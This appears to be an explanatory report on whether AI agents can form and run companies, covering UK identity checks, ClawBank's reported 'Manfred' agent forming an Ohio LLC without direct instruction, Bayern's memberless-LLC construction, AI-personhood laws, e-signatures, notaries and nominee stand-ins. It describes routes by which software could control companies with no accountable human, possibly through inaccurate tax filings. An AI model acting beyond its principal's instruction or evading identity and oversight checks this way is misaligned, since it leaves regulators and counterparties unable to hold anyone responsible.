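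Spotlight on Corruption had argued in June that verification would mean little without strong enforcement. The group learned through a freedom of information request that Companies House had sent 983,000 warning letters between November 2025 and May 2026, when the register held about 5.5 million companies. In May, 183,000 controlling persons were in default. The group also complained that fines would reach only £2,000 in the most serious cases.

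The letters are better evidence of widespread lateness than of widespread fraud, and the November figures suggest that many of the companies complied in the end. Spotlight on Corruption expects most people on the register to be honest. But its point about penalties has been stronger since the September convictions, because a fine of a few hundred pounds is a small cost to anyone using a company for serious crime.

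For AI agents, the gaps the group lists matter more than the size of the fines. As of June, the government had given no timetable for extending verification to limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors of other companies, or the officers of companies that control others. Where one company directs another, the check may have to pass through several layers before it reaches a person.

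### The Manfred case

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank posted on X that the AI agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. According to the business news site JBizNews, ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reports that ClawBank also said the agent had applied to the IRS for its own tax number (EIN) and held a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet.

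The website Claw Times reports that Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told CoinDesk that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. The crypto news outlet Unchained, summarizing CoinDesk's report, also attributes this claim to ClawBank. Most coverage of the case seems to be based on the company's own statements.

Later accounts disagree about what humans did. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz, says no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers for the IRS. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* says ClawBank's agents have a human "only at the original filing step". Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says Conder signed as the LLC's guarantor, but cites no document. Even if he did, guaranteeing a company's debts is different from controlling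 the company.

None of these accounts reproduces the Ohio articles or the tax application, and none names the responsible party, so it is unknown whose name and taxpayer number were used to set up the company. The rules at each step limit who that could have been.

| Step | What the rules call for | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio registration | Signed articles and a statutory agent's signed acceptance; no list of owners | They conflict on whether a human signed |
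| EIN | An individual who controls the company, with a personal taxpayer number | Manfred completed the form; no individual named |
| Bank account | The company's details, one individual who runs it, and a human to certify its ownership | The account is federally insured; neither the bank nor any individual named |

A copy of the Ohio filing might not show who owns Aineko, since the articles do not have to name the owner. The tax application would be more informative because it should name a person as the responsible party. Companies have not been allowed in that role since 2019, which rules out Conder's own company, Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio. Conder himself is the obvious candidate, though ClawBank has not confirmed this.

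According to BlockEden.xyz, either the application named Conder or another human, in which case Manfred does not officially control the company, or it contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate. The bank would also have needed a human's details, so the same two possibilities apply there. The post lists federal ownership reporting as a third legal problem, but this is wrong because companies formed in Ohio had been exempt since March 2025.

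JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed to have a bank account before it registered the Ohio company. If that is right, the account must have belonged to someone other than Aineko.

A named human is the more likely explanation, because it requires no false statement and resembles how comparable services work. Ramp, a financial technology company, lets AI agents start forming a company, but the founder's Social Security details go into Ramp's own application form and never pass through the agent. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes a similar service in which a person asks Anthropic's Claude to set up the company and answers its questions.

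On that reading, Manfred was a delegated agent that did an unusually large share of the paperwork. This would still be a real change, because filling in forms has discouraged people from creating companies in large numbers, and software removes much of that work. But it would not show that an agent without a principal can obtain an EIN. If the application instead named nobody who really controlled Aineko, the case would show that the IRS can issue an EIN without noticing. BlockEden.xyz reports that the EIN arrived within seconds, which left little time for an official to check who was in charge.

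Incorporation has already proved useful to ClawBank's agents. In June, ClawBank and another firm, Shodai, announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract with each other for a logo. Conder told Unchained that he had given the agents only one goal, which was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

ClawBank calls Aineko a "zero-human company", but a truthful tax application would contradict that description. Delaware may soon offer a more open route. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the state is considering a law that would allow AI agents to manage companies. AI is the stated reason for this proposal, unlike the other reforms.

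## Whether a company can exist with no human in it

Tax offices and banks ask which human controls a company, but company law may not require any human to do so. Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends his 2014 argument that American statutes already let software govern a limited liability company (LLC) with no human owner or manager. If he is right, an agent without a principal could own property and make contracts through such a company, even though no law treats the agent itself as a person.

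### An operating agreement that follows an algorithm

Bayern considers only the basic powers of a legal person, not constitutional rights. An LLC has those powers, and its operating agreement determines who may use them. Owners can write almost any arrangement into that agreement, including one that binds the company to act on a program's output, much as some firms already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates.

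The program does not need to be intelligent, but its output must be something a party could prove to a court. Bayern's examples from existing technology are an online broker of cloud computing and an algorithmic escrow agent, which holds money until the parties meet the conditions of their deal.

His construction has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, the legal term for an LLC's owner.
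2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The first and third steps are routine. The second relies on a promise to do whatever a program decides, which Bayern argues is not too vague to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer agreements. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, because under many statutes an LLC dissolves if it goes too long without members.

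### The statutes behind each version

More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* describes this as a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. The 90-day limit is not on RULLCA's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia sets no default limit and lets an LLC exist before it has any members.

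Legislators wrote some of these provisions to allow for shelf companies, which people form in advance and keep until they need one. Bayern concedes that existing memberless companies serve narrower purposes than his would, but he argues that they show a company can legally exist without members.

A second version avoids the problem of having no members. The founder forms two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that defers to software, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the 90 days never start. This version relies on the rule that one LLC may be a member of another. It also relies on the typical LLC statute having no rule like the one in Delaware's corporation law that stops a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation it controls. Without that rule, directors could use those votes to keep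 themselves in office. Bayern adds that neither company would need to vote anyway, because the operating agreements already determine what each does.

Humans could also remain as members but give up their power. Four people who want software in charge could write an agreement that lets them overrule the software only by unanimous consent, and promise one another not to interfere. RULLCA also allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval for any amendment. A law requiring every LLC to have a human member would rule out memberless and cross-owned LLCs, but not this arrangement.

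### Scherer's objections and Bayern's replies

Matthew Scherer criticised the memberless version in blog posts in 2017 and in a *Nevada Law Journal* article in 2019. As Bayern reports it, Scherer's main argument relies on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He reads RULLCA as requiring members or managers to run the company. He also infers from the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager that legislators expected humans to be in control.

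Bayern replies that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC go without members for 180 days. If the definition allows that gap, a court cannot use it to decide how long a gap may last. RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with no members technically fits the definition. The pronouns do not show that a manager must be human, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

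These replies answer the argument from definitions better than they explain why the statutes set time limits at all. A court might accept a much longer "period" in an operating agreement without accepting one that never ends. Even if the court ruled against the company, dissolution would only begin a winding-up, which can take years. During that time, the company can still sell its assets and bring lawsuits, and people who are not members may act for it.

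Scherer objects more broadly that courts would reject such a company as absurd. Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. He imagines an LLC run by a robot that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the LLC and sue. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered, or why the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. Bayern notes that lawyers once considered single-owner companies improper too. He also needs only one state to agree with him, because American courts judge a company's internal governance by the law of the state where it was formed.

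The house example helps Bayern's argument because nobody in it has lost money. A court would have a stronger reason to look behind the company if it had left a creditor unpaid or someone injured. Bayern accepts that abuse would call for a legal response, but thinks the response should address the harm rather than the company's lack of a member. He and Scherer were both predicting what courts would do.

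Scherer's objection is harder to apply to the cross-owned version, since both companies have members. Bayern says Scherer seems to accept that people who want such an arrangement could make it work in practice.

### LoPucki on crime and competition between states

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki agrees that Bayern's construction works and regards this as a serious danger. LoPucki also claims that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity, not just LLCs, in most countries.

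The danger comes partly from the company's legal identity, because people who trade with the company may never learn that software controls it. The software could build up wealth and form more companies, then put other programs in charge of them. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where software has its greatest advantage over human competitors because nobody can imprison it and it does not fear death.

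Surden's formula for deterrence supports part of this argument, since the penalty for an agent without a principal is close to zero. But a court can seize a company's assets, and a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. An agent that keeps its money in a company may therefore be easier to punish than one with no legal identity. LoPucki answers that companies can quickly move to another legal system.

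LoPucki's argument about competition also depends on that mobility. American states earn money by chartering companies, and founders can choose any state. LoPucki predicts that this leads to "no meaningful regulation at all", since a state that insisted on human control could lose business to one that did not. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because states often do not know who controls the companies they charter. The ownership reports that Congress ordered in 2021 would have helped, but the Treasury has since ended them for American companies.

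A bill in Argentina has tested the prediction. President Javier Milei's government sent it to Congress in May, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run, with or without human shareholders. The government hoped to attract AI ventures from other countries, the kind of competition LoPucki describes.

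Even so, the bill kept several humans. According to legal analyses that The Next Web cites, its most autonomous type of company would still need:

- a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature
- a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation
- a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human would create a gap in liability. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to deal with. Argentina's presidency, the Presidencia de la Nación, adds in a text that companies have to compete and can never hold a government's monopoly of power. That argument addresses the fear of a single dominant company better than it addresses LoPucki's concern about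 crime.

The government backed down in August. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She mentioned physical, human control, but also a board with at least one legal person. If the final law accepts a legal person, another company could fill the role, which might put the nearest human one step further away. The wording was still under discussion on 19 August.

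Competition between countries evidently did not stop Argentine politicians from asking for more human responsibility. This weakens LoPucki's claim that regulation is virtually impossible, but only somewhat, because a founder needs just one willing jurisdiction. Delaware's proposal to let AI agents manage companies could provide another.

### Rules that require a human

Bayern and several co-authors discussed variants of his method for English, German and Swiss law in 2017. In the United Kingdom, however, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, though the others may be companies. With the identity checks that began in November 2025, registering a new British company now requires at least one verified human director, whoever owns it.

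Several American states have company laws that provide for governance through software. A 2018 Vermont statute allows a type of LLC to be governed "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Wyoming, Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire have legal forms for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which their members typically run through smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs, usually on a blockchain, that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. Tennessee allows an LLC to choose this form and have smart contracts manage it.

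These laws give software a role in management but do not necessarily let it manage alone. The Wyoming Legislature's original text, *Article 1* (2021), allowed an "algorithmically managed" DAO as long as someone could update its smart contracts. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed that separate category. The members now manage the company, either alone or together with the smart contracts, and the founding documents must explain to what extent algorithms will manage it.

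The 2022 act also added two grounds for dissolution. A Wyoming DAO must dissolve if all its members have withdrawn, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it. The statute thus supplies both the legal provision and the party entitled to use it that Bayern found missing in his house example. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114* shows that the control requirement is still in the current text. The requirement should also cover two DAOs that own each other, but it is less clear whether four members who can act only unanimously, and have promised not to act, are in control.

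These rules are strict, but they apply only to companies that choose DAO status. An ordinary Wyoming LLC comes under the state's general LLC statute, which is based on RULLCA and leaves open Bayern's argument about default rules.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Other states have tried to settle the matter by declaring that AI is not a person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three such laws to 2022, 2023 and 2024. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Idaho and Utah laws as preventing government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

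| State | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Government bodies may not recognise AI as a legal person |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Similar to Idaho's |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Similar to Idaho's |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Bill; the House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
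| Ohio | Bill in the 2025–26 session | Would deny AI personhood and bar AI from decision-making roles in companies |
| Missouri | Bill in the 2026 session | Would declare AI non-sentient |

Some of the sponsors were thinking about companies. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the Ohio bill's sponsor said that courts must be able to hold a human responsible, not "some machine that somebody hid behind".

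Most of these laws would not affect Bayern's construction, because it does not require a court to treat software as a person. The company is the legal person, and the software only determines what the company does. Oklahoma's bill explicitly leaves the legal status of corporations unchanged, according to BillTrack50. In Tennessee, an AI agent cannot count as the "person" who forms a decentralised organisation, but the state's definition of a person includes companies, so a company whose decisions come from software might still be able to form one.

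Ohio's bill would go further by banning AI from decision-making roles. The ban would conflict with an operating agreement that defers to software if courts treated the agreement as giving the software such a role. It could also affect Aineko, the company that ClawBank says its agent Manfred formed in Ohio, depending on how much Manfred actually decides.

The laws may not be final either. The Regulatory Review criticises them for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new scientific evidence. In June 2026 it reported that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, was challenging Utah's law in court on separation-of-powers grounds.

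### A valid company without a tax number or a bank account

Even if courts fully accept Bayern's reading, a memberless company gains only legal existence and the ordinary powers of an LLC, such as owning a house or signing a contract. It still has no human in control whom it could truthfully name to the tax office or a bank. Bayern himself expects these companies to face the same outside regulation as any other LLC.

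A company whose founder withdraws later is a harder case, because the founder may already have obtained the tax number and opened the bank account, and neither ends automatically. The company would have no one to name to the IRS as its new responsible party, but the bank might keep relying on the founder's details until it had reason to check again.

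## Signatures, witnesses and notaries

A company can sign a contract only through someone or something that acts for it, and American law lets software do this for most contracts. A few documents have stricter requirements, which lawyers call formalities. A will, a deed to land or the founding papers of a German company may require a handwritten signature, a witness or a notary (an official who certifies that an identified person signed).

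### What formalities are for

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of formalities in a 1941 article, "Consideration and Form". He wanted to explain why courts refuse to enforce some sincere promises that lack the right form, and he described three functions that formalities serve. The first is evidence, since a signed paper helps a court establish later that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The second is caution, since having to stop and sign, or press a seal into wax, gives people a chance to reconsider a rash promise. Fuller called the third "channeling", which means that a recognised form lets people signal that they intend a promise to have legal force. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts casebook, counts four functions because it separates deterrence from caution.

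When software signs a document, the signature usually still provides evidence of the agreement, and that evidence may even be better because a computer can record the text, the time and the account. The signature also still signals legal intent, since the other party sees the same signature that a human would have left. Caution is harder to preserve, because an AI agent can accept twenty pages of terms without giving its principal any occasion to think about them. The principal may have thought carefully about the errand before giving the instruction, but not about the document that the agent ended up signing.

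### How software forms a contract

An ordinary signature hardly restrains an AI agent, because American lawmakers deliberately made signing easy. In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). The commissioners wanted to remove paper requirements that were holding back electronic commerce. They cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws just on keeping cancelled cheques. Every state except New York has since adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

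Under UETA, any sound, symbol or process can be a signature if a person adopts it with the intent to sign. According to the official comments, a name typed in an email, a voice on an answering machine and a click on "I agree" can all qualify. The act also defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts General Court enacted this rule almost word for word in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

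A signature requires intent, but two machines can form a contract without anyone knowing about it. The commissioners reconcile these rules by finding the intent in "the programing and use of the machine". A carmaker that sets up a computer to reorder parts when stock runs low intends to buy the parts the computer orders. Section 9 therefore attributes the signature to the person who uses the program, which, according to the comments, stops anyone from ascribing it to the machine.

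This reasoning fits a reordering program better than an agent that decides what to buy and from whom. The commissioners treated the programs of their day as tools, but they expected that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They left the courts to adapt the definition.

The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) likewise bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, on the explicit condition that the law can attribute the agents' actions to "the person to be bound". If an agent has no principal, there may be no such person, and then probably no contract. An owner who has merely forgotten an agent has a weaker argument against being bound, because UETA's comments address programs that keep dealing with others after someone has started them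 and stopped paying attention. A company with no human members, of the kind Bayern describes, would count as a person under UETA, so its software could commit it to a contract.

An agent without a principal could still make purchases without a valid contract. A hosting company that has already been paid rarely needs to enforce the contract in court, and its website accepts the click whoever makes it. A valid contract matters more to a landlord or a lender, who has to rely on promises of future payment and would want to know whom to sue.

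### When the agent makes a mistake

Section 10 of UETA protects individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and have no opportunity to prevent or correct it. An example is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website. The shopper must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that individuals may also escape purchases made by their own shopping agents under this rule, but that reading is too generous to them. According to the commissioners' comments, the rule covers only mistakes that individuals make themselves. If a shopper's own agent orders the wrong thing, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake decide the outcome, and the shopper may well have to pay.

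The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, reached a similar position in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the person who uses an automated system is responsible for its actions, and a surprising outcome alone does not remove that responsibility. Countries can choose to add an exception that prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Mona's repeated orders to the café's supplier might qualify for this exception, though the supplier could argue that it had no reason to suspect a mistake because cafés sometimes order badly.

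Developers can restore some of the caution that the law no longer requires. The law firm Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* advises developers to have agents pause and show the user a platform's terms before accepting them, or at least log the terms and show them afterwards. Showing them afterwards preserves the evidence but gives the user no chance to reconsider before the agent accepts. The Future of Privacy Forum describes companies that use confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size, partly to reduce the risk that customers will cancel.

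### The contract between two ClawBank agents

The logo deal that ClawBank and Shodai announced in June 2026 illustrates these rules. Unchained reports that, according to the companies, two ClawBank agents negotiated the scope, price, deadline and acceptance terms, and settled on a single milestone. The agents signed through a standard e-signature service and linked the document to a smart contract on Shodai's system. The companies call the result a Ricardian contract, a form that Ian Grigg introduced in 1996 to tie legal prose to machine-readable data.

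If the account is accurate and both companies exist, the contract most likely binds the companies. It does not bind the agents, which are not legal persons. A buyer who never received the logo would have to sue the company that sold it, although Shodai's cofounder Bryan Peters called the agents the "worthy counterparties" that such contracts had been waiting for. Conder, ClawBank's founder, would not normally be liable for either company's debts just because he built the agents or owned shares in the companies. He would be liable if he had guaranteed the debts, as one disputed account of the Manfred case suggests he did for Aineko.

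The deal left plenty of evidence, because there is a signed document and Shodai advertises a verifiable history of each step. But it probably involved little caution, because Conder's instruction to the agents was so open-ended that no human is likely to have weighed the price before the companies committed themselves. This matters little when the purchase is a logo, but the same law would apply to a lease, although a landlord might insist on meeting someone first.

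### Signatures for people, seals for companies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, allows only a natural person to create an electronic signature. A company instead creates an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from that company and that nobody has altered it since.

This distinction does not make every click in Europe a check that the user is human. A court may not reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest standard, and national law decides how people form contracts. The distinction matters more for qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones.

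A person has to prove their identity to a supervised provider to get the certificate needed for a qualified signature. The provider can meet them in person, accept a high-assurance electronic identity or an existing qualified certificate, or use another method that an independent body has approved. The European Commission set standards for these checks in 2025. The standards apply from 19 August 2027, according to *EUDI Wallet*, which reproduces the regulation.

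For a qualified signature, the signer must also be able to keep the signing data under their "sole control" with a high level of confidence. An agent without a principal cannot truthfully obtain a certificate in its own name. An agent acting for a principal could prepare a document and leave the principal to approve the signature. If the principal instead gave the agent the means of signing, that would undermine the assurance of sole control. The certificate would still be genuine, and a recipient could not easily tell from the document that the named person had never read it. A qualified signature is therefore excellent evidence of whose signature it is, but weaker evidence that the person considered the document before it was signed.

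Electronic seals suit software better than signatures do, because the EU regulation does not require a human to consider each document that a company seals. The company must still establish its identity to get a qualified certificate, and an authorised representative may have to appear for it. According to the regulation's original recitals, providers should be able to identify the representative if a national court or authority needs to know. The recitals also allow a representative's qualified signature to replace a qualified seal. The regulation has no general rule allowing the reverse, so a company cannot assume that a seal will suffice where the law requires a person's signature.

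Countries may also keep stricter signing rules of their own. In Germany, for instance, a private individual who guarantees someone else's debt must sign on paper, not electronically. The rule is meant to prevent hasty promises.

### Wills and deeds

Wills are the most familiar exception to electronic signing. UETA excludes them, partly because making a will is a one-sided act rather than a transaction between people. The E-Sign Act also excludes them, along with adoption and divorce papers. In England, the Wills Act 1837 requires the person making the will to sign, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses present at the same time. A deed signed by an individual needs one witness, who watches and then signs too.

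A witness can later give evidence from outside the document about who signed it and whether a relative was standing over them. The witness's presence also makes the occasion feel serious. Neither function requires paper. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a 2019 model statute that several American states have adopted, allows electronic wills and lets each state decide whether witnesses may attend by video. Under the Act, if the person making the will cannot sign, another individual may do it at their direction and in their physical presence. An AI agent therefore cannot sign for the person making the will, even when the will is electronic. In May 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended allowing electronic wills there if people make them with a reliable system.

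The signing and witnessing rules for wills restrain delegated agents but have little effect on an agent without a principal, which has no estate to leave. The rules for deeds matter more for such an agent because it may want to hold wealth as land. An electronic deed can be valid between buyer and seller under UETA. Protecting the buyer against other claimants, however, generally requires filing the deed with a public office, and these offices usually expect a notary's certificate.

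In the United States, the seller signs the deed, and the buyer usually does not have to. In Bayern's example of a robot-run company that buys a house, the company could therefore pay cash and receive the deed without sending anyone to a notary. To sell or mortgage the house later, it would normally need a human to appear before a notary on its behalf.

### What a notary has to judge

UETA and the E-Sign Act let notaries replace the ink stamp with an electronic signature, but they left in place the requirement that the signer appear before the notary in person. In the commissioners' example, a buyer emails a notarized purchase agreement to a seller, and the notary still has to be in the room with the buyer. Most states have since allowed signers to appear by video. The table follows the Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model statute that many states base their rules on, though details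 vary.

| Step | In the same room | By video |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The signer comes before the notary | The signer and notary see and hear each other live |
| Identity | The notary knows the signer, examines an identity document or hears a credible witness | The notary knows the signer, hears a credible witness or uses at least two kinds of identity proofing |
| Capacity and free will | The notary may refuse if the signer seems confused or under pressure | The notary makes the same judgement through a screen |
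| Signature | The signer signs, or confirms an earlier signature | The notary also confirms that both of them have the same document |
| Certificate | The notary completes, signs and stamps it | The certificate mentions the video link, and the notary keeps a recording |

An AI agent could draft the document and book the appointment, but it could not be the person who appears before the notary. The notary has to assess that person, including whether they seem to understand what they are doing. No other check described so far routinely requires an official to do this. The bank's rules, for example, require only that the records match.

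An American notary does not, however, vouch for the truth of a document or advise on whether signing it is a good idea. Someone signing for a company declares that they have the authority to do so, and the notary does not investigate who made the company's decision. A person who signs whatever the software has prepared, or who is paid to sign for others, can therefore pass the notary's check.

### Forming a German company by video

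German notaries do more than their American counterparts. They have to find out what the parties intend, explain the legal consequences and read the document aloud, which gives the parties another occasion to change their minds. Anyone forming a GmbH, the usual German private limited company, has to go through this. GTAI, Germany's agency for foreign trade and investment, describes an online route that avoids the journey to the notary's office. Together with the rules that govern notaries, it works like this:

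1. The founders settle the articles of association, which give the company's name, purpose, capital and shareholders. A model text is available for simple companies.
2. They join a video conference with a notary, on a system run by the Federal Chamber of Notaries.
3. Each participant proves their identity with an electronic identity card or an equivalent. The notary also receives the photograph stored electronically with the identity document and compares it with the face on the screen.
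4. The notary reads out the document, answers questions and checks that the participants understand it.
5. The participants sign with qualified electronic signatures, and so does the notary.
6. The founders pay in at least half of the minimum capital of €25,000.
7. The notary applies to the commercial register, and the company becomes a legal person on registration.

An agent could help with the articles of association and the payment, but it would have to stop at the identity check. Acting through a company would not avoid this check. A company may own a GmbH, but the notary asks for proof that the parent company exists and that the person on the call has the power to represent it. The managing director must also be a natural person. A notary who cannot be certain of a participant's identity, or doubts their legal capacity, should refuse to continue by video.

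In Ohio, a founder can file a form online without meeting anyone. Germany's procedure is also online and no longer requires travel or a handwritten signature, but an official must still talk to an identified person.

Bayern's construction requires the founder to withdraw later, and the notary also makes it harder to do so quietly. According to GTAI, transferring shares in a GmbH requires notarization, so a founder who wanted to hand them to another company would have to see a notary again. The procedure does not stop a founder from keeping the shares, appointing a willing director and letting software make the daily decisions.

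### Synthetic video and deed fraud

A notary on a video call has to trust the picture, so AI-generated faces are a problem for notaries as well as banks. The German procedure is less vulnerable than one that relies on appearance alone, because it also requires a valid electronic identity card. American rules that require two kinds of identity proofing use the same idea, although the quality of the proof depends on the methods a state approves.

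American law reformers have started to look at safeguards beyond the video call. In *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA, announced a committee on deed fraud, in which someone records a deed or mortgage that the owner never authorised. The committee will consider "dual authentication for notarial acts", an electronic notification system for notaries, alerts to landowners, a way to freeze a title, a system of known filers and a power for recording offices to flag suspicious documents.

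An alert to the real owner could expose a false deed even if synthetic video had fooled the notary. The announcement does not mention AI, and the project is at an early stage. The commission must approve a finished text, with at least twenty states voting in favour, before any legislature can adopt it as a uniform law.

### What wet signatures cost

Signature rules also burden people nobody meant to restrain. Duncan Kennedy, in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, criticises Fuller for leaving out what writers of the time called the "social" side of contract law and for playing down conflicts among the factors he identified. Both criticisms matter for wet signatures, which are made by hand in ink on paper. The effort that makes a signer pause is small for someone who lives near a notary and can take an hour off, but greater for a person with a severe tremor, a farmer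 several hours from town or a worker who loses pay for the time.

Under the model notarial statute, a person who physically cannot sign may direct another individual to sign for them in the notary's presence. The decision remains the signer's, but they must still find a helper and often reveal private business to that person.

Moving these procedures online can replace one burden with another. The German video procedure accepts German identity cards, electronic residence permits and approved European schemes, so a founder from Kenya or Canada who has none of these cannot use it. In the United States, people without a reliable connection or a long record in commercial databases may find video notarization harder than visiting an office.

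When Congress passed the E-Sign Act, it took account of people who might be unable to open electronic documents. Where a law entitles consumers to written information, a business can send it electronically only if they consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates that they can open the files. The act also doesn't guarantee the legal validity of notices of eviction, foreclosure or the loss of health insurance or utilities that are sent only electronically. These exceptions apply to what people receive rather than what they sign, and they don't stop an AI agent from entering into a contract.

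## People who lend their identity

A real person can pass the checks of notaries, banks and registries on someone else's behalf. Criminals used such stand-ins long before AI agents existed, so there is some evidence of how well the checks work against them.

### Lawful and unlawful stand-ins

Standing in for someone is often a legitimate job. Ohio's statutory agents, for example, lend a company an address. Corporate service providers file the papers that create a company, and some also supply nominees, who are listed as directors or shareholders on someone else's behalf. A foreign founder may need a nominee because the country requires a resident director, as Singapore does, while other clients want privacy.

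A straw owner falsely claims to own or control something on behalf of the person who really does. A money mule receives money in their own bank account and passes it on. The FBI distinguishes between mules who do not know they are helping a criminal, those who ignore warning signs, and those who take part deliberately.

| Role | What the person lends | Which requirement this meets | Usual legal position |
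|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory or registered agent | An address | A local address for legal papers | Lawful |
| Formation agent | The work of filing | None that calls for the owner's name | Lawful; many countries require the agent to identify the client |
| Professional nominee | A name as director or shareholder | A named or resident director | Lawful in many countries, often subject to disclosure or a licence |
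| Straw owner | A false claim of ownership or control | The bank's and tax office's questions about control | Unlawful where the real owner must be named |
| Money mule | A bank account | The bank's identity check | A crime if the mule knows enough about the money |

A nominee differs from a straw owner mainly in disclosure. A nominee director who tells the bank whom they act for allows it to identify that person, while a director who claims to be in charge gives the bank a false answer about who controls the company. According to the IRS, a company that has named a nominee on its tax number application must correct the record.

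The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, addressed nominees when it revised its Recommendation 24 in March 2022. Under the revision, a country can require nominees to tell the company and the relevant registry that they are nominees and who instructs them. It can instead license nominees and have an authority record the same information, or ban nominees.

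The FATF defines a nominator as an individual, a group of individuals or a legal person, so a nominee who works for a delegated agent can name the agent's principal. The standard does not provide for a nominee who takes instructions from an agent without a principal and so has nobody to name. If the agent operated through one of Bayern's memberless companies, the nominee could name the company, but beneficial ownership rules would still call for a human behind it.

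Many companies can also rely on one person's identity. In a complaint filed in May, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) asked a court to dissolve 835 companies that had given the same rented mailbox in Denver as their address. The mailbox company had rented it to one individual, who had filed the notarized postal form for himself alone. According to the complaint, he had no authority to let the companies use the address, and the mailbox company had not given them permission.

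These allegations don't establish that the man knew about the companies, but they illustrate how little one notarized check can reveal about how an address is later used. The Colorado Attorney General also says state registration helps fraudsters open bank accounts and obtain further registrations. More than 800 money services businesses, about a fifth of Colorado's total, were registered to mailboxes in the same building.

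### The "Global Shell Games" experiment

Many people who want an untraceable company buy one from a corporate service provider. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often these providers ask who the buyer is. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to supply.

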